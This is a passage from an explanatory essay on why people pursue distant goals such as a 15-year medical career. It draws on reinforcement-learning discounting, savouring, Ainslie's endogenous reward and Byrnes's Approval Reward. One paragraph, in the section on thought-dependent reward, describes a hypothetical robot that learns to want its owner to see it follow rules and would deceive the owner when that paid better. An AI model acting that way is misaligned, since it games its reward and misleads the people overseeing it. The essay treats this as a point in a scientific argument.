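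Byrnes's desire for cake began with a slice of cake, but a medical student has never worked as a doctor. The weighted sum lets a new goal get its value from familiar concepts. Suppose the idea of being a doctor activates "helping people" with a weight of 0.4, "being respected" with 0.3 and "a secure income" with 0.2, but also "working at night" with −0.3. If all four are fully active, the idea is worth 0.6 the first time she considers it. No chain of events has to connect it to a primary reward 15 years away, because all four concepts are active now. But the estimate may be badly wrong, since she hasn't experienced how these things combine in a doctor's life.

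Experiments show that people can also learn from outcomes that have never been associated with a reward. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) found that people could learn which actions to choose when new images took the place of rewards. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. The prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a goal in mind, seemed to influence these signals.

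Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, used a similar task to test how well such goals work. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, the screen first showed two abstract fractal images, one labelled as the goal, and a correct answer produced the goal image.

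| Goal images | Participants | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so a label was enough to make a meaningless image a useful signal for learning. The gap was smaller when the images stayed the same, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from having to remember a new goal on every trial. But a gap remained, and Molinaro and Collins also found signs that the goal images were less rewarding than points.

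In another set of experiments in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) tested whether goals are easier to learn from when they follow a simple rule. The images were geometric figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In one condition, a single feature separated goals from non-goals. For example, all the goals might be filled figures. In the other, all three features mattered, so the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. The 51 participants learned the keys better when a single feature was enough to identify the goals.

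In the harder condition, a weighted sum of separate features cannot distinguish goals from non-goals, because each shape, colour and fill appears in half of each group. Participants still learned well above chance. People must be able to value a particular combination as a concept of its own, or recognise it some other way, such as by remembering the labelled image. The same may be true of a career. A student might enjoy both surgery and working alone but not be attracted to the idea of performing surgery alone.

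Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, the small store of information they can keep in mind at once. If the goal stays consistent, people then reduce it to a simple rule and move it into long-term memory. Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, report a related effect, in which high-value abstract representations increasingly guided people's choices as they learned. If this also happens over years, a goal such as becoming a doctor has an advantage, because it can stay the same and is easy to state.

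These experiments do not prove that participants wanted the images for their own sake. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) points out that people in laboratory tasks may pursue an assigned goal only to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. A goal image may also just be a sign that participants pressed the right key. Rigoli suggests that people can also acquire goals by adopting what they see others pursue. A girl who admires her aunt, a doctor, might come to value a medical career this way years before she knows much about the work.

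### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Researchers have not agreed on what a goal is in reinforcement learning. *What’s the Goal?* lists several definitions in use, including a desired state, a reward function and a set of rules for a task. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, treats a goal as a reward function that the agent selects for itself. The agent receives 1 when it is in the goal state g and 0 otherwise. To choose between goals, it adds up the TD errors it expects from pursuing each one, with later errors discounted by γ. Nearly all the intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving

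U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

where V_g(s) is the actual value of pursuing the goal from state s and V̂_g(s) is the agent's current estimate of it. The difference is zero for a goal that the agent already knows how to reach and has valued correctly. It is also zero for an impossible goal that the agent correctly regards as worthless. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that it can achieve but has not yet mastered.

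Attaching value to an idea could explain why people devote themselves to arbitrary achievements. Gershman's examples include a man who visited 46,495 pubs and a window cleaner who finished three standard office windows in 9.14 seconds. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and needs testing against human choices.

The theory still discounts distant goals. If reaching a goal ends the task, a goal n steps away has a value of at most γⁿ. As long as the agent's estimates aren't negative, the expected surprise can't be larger than that. The agent would therefore choose almost any nearer goal over a medical career, for the same reason as in the textbook calculation. Gershman's proposal helps explain how an arbitrary outcome can become a goal, but a 15-year goal would still need something like Byrnes's temporally extended concepts.

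### Saving plans in the monkey amygdala

Some of the best evidence that brains assign value to a whole plan comes from monkeys that saved up drinks. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards* (2025) reviews these experiments by Grabenhorst and colleagues, who recorded from single neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. On each trial, a monkey could drink its accumulated reward or save it to grow at an interest rate signalled on a screen. The monkeys saved for longer when the rate was high. Their reaction times early in a saving sequence predicted how long they would keep saving, which suggests that they were following a plan.

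Some neurons reflected the value of the whole saving sequence. One was most active at the start of each trial when the monkey was going to end the sequence on the fifth trial, which was the length it chose most often at that interest rate. The researchers found 93 neurons that tracked the value of the planned sequence and another 92 that tracked its length. These signals usually disappeared when the researchers told the monkeys when to save and when to drink, even though the rewards came at similar times. Other neurons became steadily more active as the monkey progressed, and faster when the planned sequence was short. When people did a version of the task with milkshakes, activity in the amygdala reflected both the value and the length of their saving plan before they made their first choice.

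If the same concept stays active from planning to outcome, we would expect a signal for the plan's value to recur on every trial. This recurrence is harder to explain with a simple chain, in which value should rise as the reward gets closer. But the plan's value did depend on delay. It rose with the length of the sequence up to a point and then fell, probably because waiting and repeated responses made the plan less attractive. This is compatible with the weighted sum if the length of the wait is one of the concepts in the plan, which is plausible given the neurons that track length. Ordinary discounting could produce the same preferences.

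The experiments used sequences of only a few trials, and the animals had already learned what the cues meant, so the results can't show that one experience is enough to give a plan value or that the value would last for years. The recordings also don't establish that these neurons cause the animal to persist, although the neurons' signals weakened when the monkey made an error.

### How long value lasts when no reward arrives

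A concept that stays active can acquire value quickly, but under the textbook rule it also loses value while the person waits. Suppose that a thought stays the same and no reward arrives. The next state is then the same as the current one, and the TD rule becomes

V ← V + α [ 0 + γV − V ] = V [ 1 − α(1 − γ) ]

Each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the value. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, that fraction is one thousandth, so about 37% of the value is left after 1,000 updates. At 0.3 seconds per update, 1,000 updates take five minutes. A student who thought about becoming a doctor for ten minutes a day would have less than a millionth of the original value left after a week, even if she lost none while thinking about other things.

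When the reward does arrive, it restores some of the value. Suppose that a person repeats the same experience many times, and that each time the thought goes through D updates without reward before a final reward of A. For a small learning rate, the losses while waiting come to about Dα(1 − γ)V, and the gain at the end is α(A − V). The value settles where the two are equal:

V = A / [ 1 + (1 − γ)D ]

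This is the hyperbolic formula, with k equal to 1 − γ. It appears because one concept covers the whole wait and can have only one value. If learning pauses during interruptions, D includes only the time spent on the thought. If someone thinks about a holiday for an hour in total and γ is 0.99, the thought's value would settle at 1/121 of the holiday's value. That is still very little, but far more than exponential discounting over a month would leave.

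In Byrnes's circuit, an unchanging thought keeps its value until an override comes, because the discount factor γ is set to 1 and the signal that trains the predictor is therefore identical to its output. Byrnes leaves out time discounting to keep the model simple but accepts that the brain may use it. The stimulation study of a hardwired TD circuit suggests that it does, because the dopamine response fitted the same error term that makes an unchanging thought lose value when γ is below 1. Artificial stimulation differs from holding a thought in mind, so the result is not conclusive, but it casts doubt on the assumption that a thought can keep its value indefinitely.

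A cue can keep its learned value after the outcome it predicts loses its own. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) in which rats learned that a cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar water with a chemical that made them ill, so the sugar water lost its appeal. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue. Byrnes's circuit and textbook TD learning can both explain this, because the rats had not yet experienced anything that would correct the cue's value.

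An override can also occur when nothing happens. Byrnes cites the psychiatrist David Burns, who overcame a fear of heights at school by standing on top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly went away. Byrnes thinks the fear predictor kept producing the same output until innate circuitry cut off the bodily alarm and corrected the predictor. If valence worked the same way, a hopeful thought might also lose its value after a long enough wait. Byrnes doesn't say whether this happens or how long it would take.

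Long before she becomes a doctor, a medical student will also have many experiences that override the value of her goal, such as failed exams and exhausting night shifts. These happen while she is thinking about medicine, and each one pulls the value of the idea towards how she feels at that moment. If the idea starts at 0.6 and α is 0.1, ten overrides of −0.5 reduce it to about −0.12, and she would then drop the thought. For the goal to stay attractive, good experiences have to occur while she has it in mind. Some can come from events, such as a kind word from a patient. Byrnes thinks others can come from thought alone, just as someone lying in bed can make herself laugh by remembering a joke.

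## Reward from imagining the future

A medical student may go for months without a kind word from a patient and still look forward to being a doctor. If looking forward is rewarding in itself, her goal can keep its value through those months, and she doesn't have to wait 15 years for the first reward. Economists worked out a version of this idea in the 1980s. George Ainslie goes much further, arguing that distant goals depend on reward that people produce in imagination.

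### Savouring and dread

In the standard economic model, a restaurant meal has utility (how much something is worth to a person) only when the person eats it. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein point out in *Intertemporal choice* that the model ignores the wait between booking the meal and eating it, which can also be pleasant or unpleasant.

George Loewenstein showed in 1987 that the wait for an outcome can change what people choose. He asked students how much they would pay for a hypothetical kiss from a film star of their choice after various delays. On average, they offered the most for a kiss three days away. They also said they would pay more to avoid a hypothetical electric shock years away than an immediate one. A model that only discounts delayed outcomes predicts the opposite in both cases. Loewenstein proposed that people savour good events in advance and dread bad ones.

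In his model, what a person feels in one period includes a share of what she expects later:

u = v₀ + s [ ρv₁ + ρ²v₂ + ρ³v₃ + … ]

Here v₀ is the utility of what happens now, v₁ the utility of what happens in the next period, and so on. The number s sets how strong anticipation is, and ρ, between 0 and 1, how much weaker it gets with each period of distance. If a single event worth 1 is D days away and the person discounts her feelings by γ per day, its total value today is

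V = γ^D + s [ ρ^D + γρ^(D−1) + … + γ^(D−1)ρ ]

The first term is the value of the event itself, and the bracket is the sum of the savouring on each day before it. With γ at 0.95, ρ at 0.7 and s at 0.2, the event is worth 1 if it happens now, 1.15 in three days, 0.92 in ten days and 0.33 in thirty. For an unpleasant event the signs reverse, so a short delay makes it worse and a person is better off having it now.

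Brain imaging provides some evidence for dread. Berns and colleagues report that activity in pain-related regions rises while people wait for a painful shock, and that those with the largest rise are the most inclined to choose an earlier shock. The evidence for savouring is harder to interpret. Regions such as the ventral striatum respond when people expect money or a pleasant drink, but the waits in these experiments are so short that the regions might be responding to the announcement rather than the wait.

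In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to include preferences about feelings of this kind, such as hope and anxiety. The ordinary theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and ignores how the person feels before she learns the result. In their version, a student might prefer to hear her exam result later, although the date doesn't affect her mark. Her preferences can also change once the anxious period is over, so she may abandon a plan that seemed best in advance.

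Savouring, with the numbers above, is too weak to make a career 15 years away motivating. It adds at most 56% to the discounted value of a distant event, and an event one year away is already discounted to about a hundred-millionth of its value. If anticipation doesn't fade with distance (ρ = 1), the bracket becomes (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ), which approaches 20 as D grows, so savouring alone is worth about 4 even for a very distant event. This also implies that the person would rather postpone a holiday forever than take it. Anticipation can therefore support a very distant goal only if the goal feels nearly as good to think about from 15 years away as from a week away.

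### Why an experience days away should count for nothing

Ainslie reaches a similar conclusion from how impatient people are about comfort. He notes that most studies of delay use money that the participants don't urgently need. Someone who chooses between $50 now and $100 in a year will feel much the same for the rest of the afternoon either way. People are far less patient when the choice affects how they feel in the next few minutes. In the studies he cites, adults who strongly preferred six pieces of food to two usually wouldn't wait two minutes for the six. Volunteers often refused to wait two minutes for four times as much access to a video game, and students chose immediate relief from a loud noise over much longer relief that would start within about a minute.

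The food choice gives a rough discount rate. For a person who finds two pieces now as good as six in two minutes, the hyperbolic formula gives 2 = 6/(1 + 2k), so k is 1 per minute. Those who refused to wait must have a higher k. At 1 per minute, a reward a week away keeps about 1/10,000 of its value, and one 15 years away about 1/7,900,000. An exponential curve through the same two points would reduce tomorrow's reward to about 10^(−344) of its value.

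Yet people go without comfort for years, give up addictions and even hold out under torture for the sake of distant outcomes. Ainslie concludes that the value of these outcomes can't be what remains after discounting them. Something has to reward the person now, about as strongly as a snack or a video game does, because it competes with them.

The calculation probably overstates how steeply people discount. Waiting two minutes in a laboratory is boring, and four extra pieces of food may not be worth the boredom. If so, we could infer little from that choice about how the same person values a feast next week. People can also seem impatient because they have only a vague idea of what the later reward will be like. But even if k were a thousand times smaller, an experience 15 years away would have a weight of only about 1/7,900.

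Ainslie's conclusion also depends on ruling out the alternatives. He argues convincingly against discounted reward from the outcome itself, and separately against long chains of secondary reinforcers, but he doesn't rule out Byrnes's proposal that an idea can have learned value regardless of when the outcome would occur. If γ is below 1, though, that value would fade without reward, and a reward from thinking would be one way to restore it.

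### Endogenous reward and hedonic importance

Ainslie (2013) uses the term "endogenous reward" for reward that no outside event causes, releases or limits. People spend a lot of time remembering, fantasising and planning, and he reasons that these activities must produce reward or they could not compete for attention. The reward is sometimes strong enough to call an emotion, but more often people would just say they find something interesting or important.

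His simplest example is solitaire, because nothing outside the game depends on the cards. A player starts with a slight interest in how the game will come out. Each card she turns then becomes good or bad news, which makes her more interested. To explain this by secondary reinforcement, we would have to suppose that winning at solitaire predicts some larger success in life.

Ainslie calls what the player has built up "hedonic importance". Like a larger stake in a bet, greater importance makes a win more rewarding and a loss more painful. People speak both of giving importance to something and of finding it important, and Ainslie thinks both descriptions are right. To show that importance isn't simply a matter of choice, he imagines a billionaire who offers a player a million dollars to make the next turn of the cards extremely important to her, and who will check her body for signs of suspense.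 She can't do it, but people do come to care that much about worthless outcomes when they have enough time. Someone who moves to a new city can decide on the first day to support the local team, but Ainslie suggests that it takes much longer before a defeat can really upset her.

Importance changes partly with people's expectations about themselves. Someone watching a frightening film can calm down by telling herself it is only a story, but the rest of the film will excite her less, and she is more likely to calm herself the same way at the next film. A student who stops caring about one exam may likewise find that the next exam matters less to her. In Ainslie's view, people can't reward themselves at will because endogenous reward depends on an appetite they can use up.

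He thinks most endogenous reward comes with practical activities rather than games. When the medical student passes an exam, she gets a tiny amount of reward from the discounted prospect of a career, and a much larger amount because she has staked importance on becoming a doctor and has just had a win. The exam produces this larger reward better than an arbitrary target would, because she can't redefine it whenever she is doing badly. But if she came to see her studies as pointless, passing would lose most of its appeal.

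Ainslie supports this with an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues. Students could hand in paperwork nearby or at a place 15 minutes' walk away, and received a chocolate at either one. Most made the walk only when the distant place offered a different kind of chocolate, even though students valued the two kinds equally. Those who walked also reported feeling happier than those who stayed. A very slight reason seems to have been enough to make the walk worth doing. However, the students may just have preferred walking to sitting around and wanted an excuse, and the experiment didn't measure any reward from imagining the chocolate.

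### A future that people construct

If the reward comes from imagination, it doesn't have to match what the outcome will be worth when it arrives. Ainslie accepts this and writes that the real worth of future goods is "not a perception but a construct". He compares endogenous reward to fiat money, which isn't backed by gold and keeps its value only as long as something prevents inflation.

Ainslie (2007), in *Foresight has to pay off in the present moment*, suggests that imagined futures motivate people by arousing emotion now, and that how strongly they motivate depends more on how much they stand out from other possible scenarios than on how accurate they are. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, adds that people can't observe abstract or distant goals directly, so they adopt beliefs as proxies for them. A belief that makes a good story may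 then become a goal in its own right.

Part of Ainslie's evidence is that people's discounting of imagined futures doesn't fit their impatience about comfort. When asked about money, people typically treat $4,000 now as equal to $10,000 in ten years, which gives a k of 0.15 per year. The food choice gave a k of 1 per minute, or 526,000 per year. That is about 3.5 million times as steep, so a single innate curve can hardly explain both. Measured values of k also differ by a factor of hundreds between people, but by a factor of less than ten between animals of one species. Ainslie infers that people who answer questions about the distant future are applying their own idea of what a delay should mean.

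Ainslie also cites studies that found hyperbolic discount curves when nobody had to wait. Volunteers valued an imaginary past prize less the longer ago they were supposed to have won it, and the decline followed a hyperbola. In another study, people choosing between $20 in 60 days and a larger sum in 180 days discounted as if the 60th day were the present. Ainslie treats this result with caution until someone replicates it. These findings make it plausible that the hyperbola comes partly from how people judge distance in general, but they don't show that imagining the later sum produced any reward.

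Ainslie's work on addiction illustrates what the construction would do. Addicts often expect cancer or prison, and he sees little sign that they predict their future unhappiness less accurately than other people, but they seem to care less about it. On his account, a smoker can fully believe that she will get ill and still smoke, because the belief hasn't acquired enough hedonic importance to compete with a cigarette. A goal can also lose its importance, as when people lose interest in a team or fall out of love.

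In Loewenstein's model, savouring is a fixed share of what the event will be worth, so a better holiday brings more pleasure in advance and a cancelled one brings none. Ainslie differs mainly in thinking that people can savour a holiday they will never have time for, and dread an object they know to be harmless.

### What a rewarding thought is worth

TD learning shows how little reward it would take to sustain a goal. Suppose that a thought stays the same and brings a reward r at every time step. The rule is then

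V ← V + α [ r + γV − V ]

The value stops changing when r + γV = V, which gives

V = r / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and r at 0.01, the value settles at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update still removes a thousandth of the thought's value but now adds 0.001, so the two cancel out when the value is 1. The value approaches 1 from any starting point. A thought that starts at zero reaches 0.63 after 1,000 updates, which take five minutes at 0.3 seconds each, and 0.95 after fifteen minutes.

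The delay to the outcome doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the size of the outcome. To include an outcome worth A that arrives after D steps, we can write

V = r (1 − γ^D) / (1 − γ) + γ^D A

Five minutes before the outcome, γ^D is 0.00004, so an outcome worth 100 adds 0.004 to a total of about 1. Earlier than that, almost all the value comes from the thinking. The goal would be worth as much to the student if her career were 50 years away, or if it were never going to happen and she didn't know.

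Unpleasant work reduces the total. If the thought of becoming a doctor brings 0.01 per step and revising anatomy subtracts 0.005, the value of revising with that thought in mind is 0.5. If revising subtracts more than 0.01, the value becomes negative and she stops. A 1% chance at each step of being distracted by something worth nothing lowers the value of the thought alone from 1 to about 0.5. And if a video game brings 0.02 per step, it is worth 2 and she will play it instead, which is why Ainslie insists that imagined futures have to be as rewarding as present entertainment.

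The formula also doesn't explain why she works, since a pleasant daydream about being a doctor could bring the same reward of 0.01 even if she never studied anatomy. The reward can support effort only if it depends on how real the plan seems to her or on her progress, as it does when she has staked importance on her exams.

The result also depends on the learning rule. With γ equal to 1, the value of a constantly rewarding thought would rise without limit, so present reward helps only an agent that discounts. Byrnes's circuit avoids this problem because its predictor learns the next override rather than a sum. If innate circuitry responded to the thought with a signal of 0.01 each time, the thought's value would settle at 0.01. To keep a goal's value at 1, the signal would have to be 1 whenever it came.

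### Whether endogenous reward explains anything

The theory may only rename what it should explain. We observe that the student persists, infer that the thought of being a doctor is rewarding, and then say that she persists because of the reward. The formula has the same weakness, because choosing r = (1 − γ)V gives a perfect fit for any value V and any discount factor γ. It proves that a small present reward could sustain a distant goal, but not that such a reward exists.

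Ainslie acknowledges that, under conventional theory, people shouldn't be able to produce their own rewards, because reward would then be selecting itself. He relies on appetite to avoid this circularity, but admits that these appetites are so hard to pin down that most have no name. He says his account falls far short of the mathematical models for external rewards, and he knew of no controlled research on whether people pay more for outcomes than those outcomes are objectively worth. He also thinks it is probably impossible to separate hedonic importance experimentally from willpower, which he explains as a bargain between a person's present and future selves. Both depend on what people predict about their own behaviour, so an experimenter can't easily change one without changing the other. He suggests that computer models might do better than experiments.

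The theory would be stronger if someone could measure the reward separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. Dopamine activity might, in principle, make this possible. If a valued thought brings no reward, dopamine activity should settle slightly below its baseline, as it did under steady stimulation. If the thought brings enough reward to sustain its value, the TD error is zero and activity should stay at the baseline. With γ at 0.99 and V at 1, the TD errors in the two cases differ by only 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in a person whose thoughts keep changing.

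Indirect evidence is easier to get but has other explanations. Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019), in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, found that imagining the future made people more patient only if they reported experiencing it vividly. This could mean that vivid images are rewarding or just that they make the later outcome seem more real. The exam example is also ambiguous. Ainslie expects exams to lose their appeal once a student believes that they lead nowhere, but the same would happen if exams were ordinary secondary reinforcers. The two accounts differ when the student still believes in the goal but its eventual reward is so distant that its discounted value is negligible. A secondary reinforcer should then weaken, while an endogenous reward need not, but nobody has tested this over 15 years.

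Fear of the future is another difficulty. If people think about distant outcomes because doing so is rewarding, they should avoid thinking about a disease they might get in old age. Some do, but others worry about it constantly or quit smoking because of it. Ainslie answers that even painful thoughts must briefly reward attention, then reduce other reward for a longer period. A person who discounts steeply would keep taking the brief reward. This answer keeps the principle that all attention depends on reward, but it assumes another reward that nobody has observed directly.

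It is also unclear where endogenous reward would come from in the brain. Ainslie thinks it needs no innate trigger, and that people can attach it to almost anything that makes a good bet. In a 2019 note to the 2013 paper, he concedes that many rewards that seem endogenous will turn out to have an innate part, especially when other people are involved. His example is a companion's smile, which people may be born ready to find rewarding.

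## Identity, pride and imagined approval

Steven Byrnes gives innate social reward a much larger part in motivation than Ainslie does. He proposes that the brain has a built-in reward for other people's approval, which people trigger all day by imagining what others would think of them. A medical student who passes an exam can feel good at once by picturing her parents hearing the news. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) he argues that it is what usually keeps people working on long plans.

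### What triggers Approval Reward

The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. In Byrnes's example, he is with a woman called Zoe, and he feels good when she seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad. So he wants her to like him and what he is doing. Byrnes attributes this to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but their existence is still a hypothesis.

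Some people's opinions matter more than others'. Byrnes thinks the reward depends on whether someone feels like a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. Thirteen-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and care little what 40-year-olds think. A student may remember for months a kind remark from a surgeon she admires, but forget the same remark from a stranger by the evening.

The reward of approval generalises from real encounters to similar situations, including ones in which a person only imagines how she looks to someone else. Imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but it is immediate and always available. People often call the feeling it produces pride. Byrnes guesses that many people turn to imagined approval thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone he respects praises one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he concluded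 that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph.

This idea has a long history. A reader of Byrnes's post compared it to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in which people want to be worthy of praise as well as to receive it, and judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them.

Another reader suggested that people might learn to seek approval because it is a good rule of thumb in an unpredictable world. Byrnes answered that approval-seeking starts early in life and appears reliably, that people differ in how much they care about fitting in, and that they generally can't stop caring about admiration even when they know it will bring them nothing else. These observations make an innate reward for approval plausible but don't prove that it exists. Small children also get food and comfort from the adults who approve of them, so approval could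 start as a secondary reinforcer.

### A reward that depends on thoughts

Most reward functions in reinforcement learning are "behaviorist", meaning they depend only on what the agent does and the visible results. Approval Reward would be non-behaviorist, because it also depends on what the person is thinking. If two students sit at the same desk with the same textbook and only one imagines her grandmother being proud of her, only she gets the reward.

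Byrnes imagines a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice that the robot has followed a rule. Byrnes expects that the robot would learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, rather than take pride in following them, and that it would deceive the owner when that worked better. The button depends on what the owner sees, whereas a person's reward circuitry depends on her own thoughts and so can reward her for keeping a rule when she is alone.

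Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people want to have some desires and not others. Any agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it, because the desire makes success more likely. But people also judge a desire by whether their friends and idols would admire it. Someone whose friends love solitary walks and laugh at bookworms will think of walking as what she really wants and of reading in bed as a weakness. If her friends were bookish, she would think the opposite. Similarly, a student surrounded by people who admire doctors may see studying as her true wish and playing a video game as a mere urge, even if the game attracts her more.

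This can strengthen a long-term goal, but it can also replace one. If the student's new friends would admire her for leaving medicine to paint, Approval Reward would draw her towards painting. Byrnes thinks people resist such changes somewhat, partly because approval also affects whom they admire. A student who hopes to impress a particular person years from now also has an ordinary reason to keep her goal.

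### The doctor, the car and the donor

Byrnes applies the idea to an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and starts by taking a chemistry class. He calls the discount factor "clearly irrelevant" here, because she has never been a doctor. Something has to motivate her now, and he claims it is "almost always an immediate Approval Reward signal".

The discount factor γ applies to rewards she foresees as well as to ones she has had, so it still matters despite her lack of experience. The length of the delay stops mattering only if she gets enough reward today.

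In Byrnes's second example, someone is saving money to buy a car in three months. Byrnes thinks the saver is already enjoying it because her pride outweighs the unpleasant part, even though saving looks like a sacrifice now for a benefit later. She probably tells her friends about the plan and her progress, or at least imagines telling them.

Byrnes's third example is "earning to give", which means taking a better-paid job to give more money to charity. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Byrnes says that people hearing about earning to give for the first time generally assume the donor is lying and wants the job for its perks and status. He thinks this is because people expect the first step of a long plan to bring approval. When they can't see where the approval would come from, they suspect that the planner is hiding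 something or is a Machiavellian sociopath. He adds that the practice has become more common over the past decade, probably because a community now admires it.

A simpler explanation for the suspicion, though, is that a high salary is an obvious selfish motive, so listeners would have doubts even if approval had nothing to do with long plans. The growth of earning to give fits Byrnes's view better, but a community also provides information, advice and examples to copy, any of which could have persuaded more people to try it.

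### What approval adds to a valued idea

Byrnes's earlier account of valued concepts can already explain why the student makes a plan. He says much the same in a reply to a reader. He thinks people generally do something either because it has regularly brought a reward within a second or so, or because it is a means to something they consciously have in mind. The chemistry class could easily be an example of the second, with no approval involved.

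Approval is more useful for explaining why the plan stays attractive. After many overrides in Byrnes's circuit, a thought's value settles near the average of the innate signals. Suppose the student has ten bad moments in one week while thinking about medicine, each with a signal of −0.5. If a friend's admiration produces a signal of 0.8, seven such moments keep the average above zero. If imagined admiration produces only 0.1, she needs more than fifty, which is still easy for someone who imagines approval hundreds of times a day.

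Approval can also reward the work, not just the dream. The student can more easily imagine her friends admiring her while she revises anatomy than while she plays a game on the sofa. The link between approval and work is imperfect, because she may also get approval just for saying she wants to be a doctor.

A reader asked why evolution would make approval rewarding in itself, when people could work out that allies are useful. Byrnes compared approval to pain. People who can't feel pain, for instance because of leprosy, are often careless about injuries even though they know the injuries will harm them later. Knowing about a distant consequence is often too weak a motive on its own. The comparison supports the view that the student needs some reward in the present, but that reward could be something other than approval.

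### Is the motive almost always approval?

Several readers thought Byrnes attributed too much to Approval Reward. One said that a concept broad enough to cover saving for a car could explain almost any behaviour, and that it was unclear what Approval Reward predicts that other theories don't. Another argued that making progress feels good in itself, and gave the example of their ageing parents, who had taken up exercise only partly for their child's approval.

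Byrnes agreed that Approval Reward is one of many dozens of innate drives and that others can also lead to long-term planning. His example is that when he is hungry, he may go out to buy food even though he is embarrassed to do so. This is a large concession, but the example covers only an hour, and he is hungry throughout. It doesn't show which other drive could keep someone going through 15 years of training. Curiosity might, since a student can find something interesting in medicine almost every day, and so might fear of poverty.

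Solitary projects are the hardest to judge. If a man spends ten years on a novel that he shows to nobody, Byrnes can say that the man imagines future readers, perhaps without being aware of it. That may be true, but if unnoticed thoughts count, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory. A fair test would change the approval he can imagine but not his chances of finishing and publishing the novel. If he learns that the writers he most admires despise novels like his, for example, he should lose interest. It would be evidence against the theory if he carried on as before and had found nobody else to admire.

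Some secret projects don't seem to need an imagined audience. A woman who saves money for two years to leave a violent husband may feel proud, but fear and the prospect of safety are enough to explain what she does.

Byrnes's account can help explain why people pursue unpopular projects, since the approval they imagine need not come from the people around them. A scientist whose colleagues laugh at her theory may look to a historical figure who was also ridiculed, and someone who rebels against his family usually has other people he wants to be like. One reader described deliberately replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character. The reader then began to feel pride in selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and felt little when loved ones died. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that people can change their imagined audience and that the change can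 affect what they find rewarding.

People with little or no Approval Reward would provide a better test, and Byrnes thinks sociopaths are such people. If long plans almost always depend on approval, sociopaths should rarely complete them. Some are lazy and impulsive, as another reader remarked, but Byrnes attributes this to chronically low physiological arousal, which makes them bored and hungry for thrills. He considers one of his former bosses a high-functioning sociopath, and that boss became head of research at a major American university, which normally takes decades. If Byrnes is right about him, a person can carry out a very long plan with hardly any Approval Reward.

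Byrnes also says he is mainly describing the median person, rather than nerds or unusually "agential" people, a group he says includes most successful scientists and company founders. His claim is therefore weakest for some of the people with the most distant goals. Approval probably helps most medical students persist, but no one has measured how often it is the main motive, so "almost always" is a guess.

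### Each choice as a test case

Ainslie has another explanation of persistence, which doesn't depend on an audience. He agrees that the wishes of family and friends are a major incentive for self-control, but these people have aims of their own and may not be around when temptation comes. People also control themselves with personal rules, such as "I study every evening". These rules have force because people use their present behaviour to predict their future behaviour. If the student watches television tonight, she has reason to expect to do the same tomorrow. Each choice becomes a test case for all the later ones, so much more than one evening's work depends on it.

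Hyperbolic discounting makes this effective. Suppose that an evening of television is worth 6 to the student immediately, while an evening of study is worth 10 the next day, when she can follow the lecture. With k at 1 per day, studying is worth 10/(1 + 1) = 5 tonight, so she watches television. But if she expects tonight's choice to settle the following evenings too, she compares two sums:

Television: 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

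Study: 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1))

where n is the number of evenings that she treats as a single choice.

| Evenings in the bundle | Total value of television | Total value of study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.50 | 12.83 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 17.18 |
| 30 | 23.97 | 30.27 |

Studying has the higher total value when four or more evenings are bundled together. Television has a large advantage only on the first evening, because immediate rewards get full weight. On later evenings both rewards are delayed and the discount curve is flatter, so the larger reward counts for more. Under exponential discounting, television would have the higher total however many evenings were bundled. If value halves every day, television and studying are again worth 6 and 5 tonight, and every later evening adds to the totals in the same ratio.

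Experiments have found the effect in rats as well as people. Ainslie and John Monterosso reported in 2003 that rats were more willing to wait for a larger amount of sugar water when one choice determined a series of three rewards. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found in 2001 that students became more patient when they had to make five weekly choices at once. The effect was smaller when the experimenters only suggested to students that their present choice might indicate their later ones. The experiments with forced series show that adding up rewards changes preferences, but not that people bundle their choices spontaneously. The smaller effect is therefore more relevant to personal rules.

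Bundling alone can't make a distant career motivating. Suppose the student must study on all 5,479 evenings over 15 years and the only reward is the career at the end. With the same k, one evening's equal share of the career beats one evening of television only if the career is worth about 180 million. If she treats all the evenings as one choice, the career needs to be worth about 302,000, which is far less but still equal to 50,000 evenings of television. Ainslie accepts this limit and uses the term "far future" for the period whose rewards are too distant to compete with present ones, even when bundled. He argues that these distant rewards need the support of endogenous reward.

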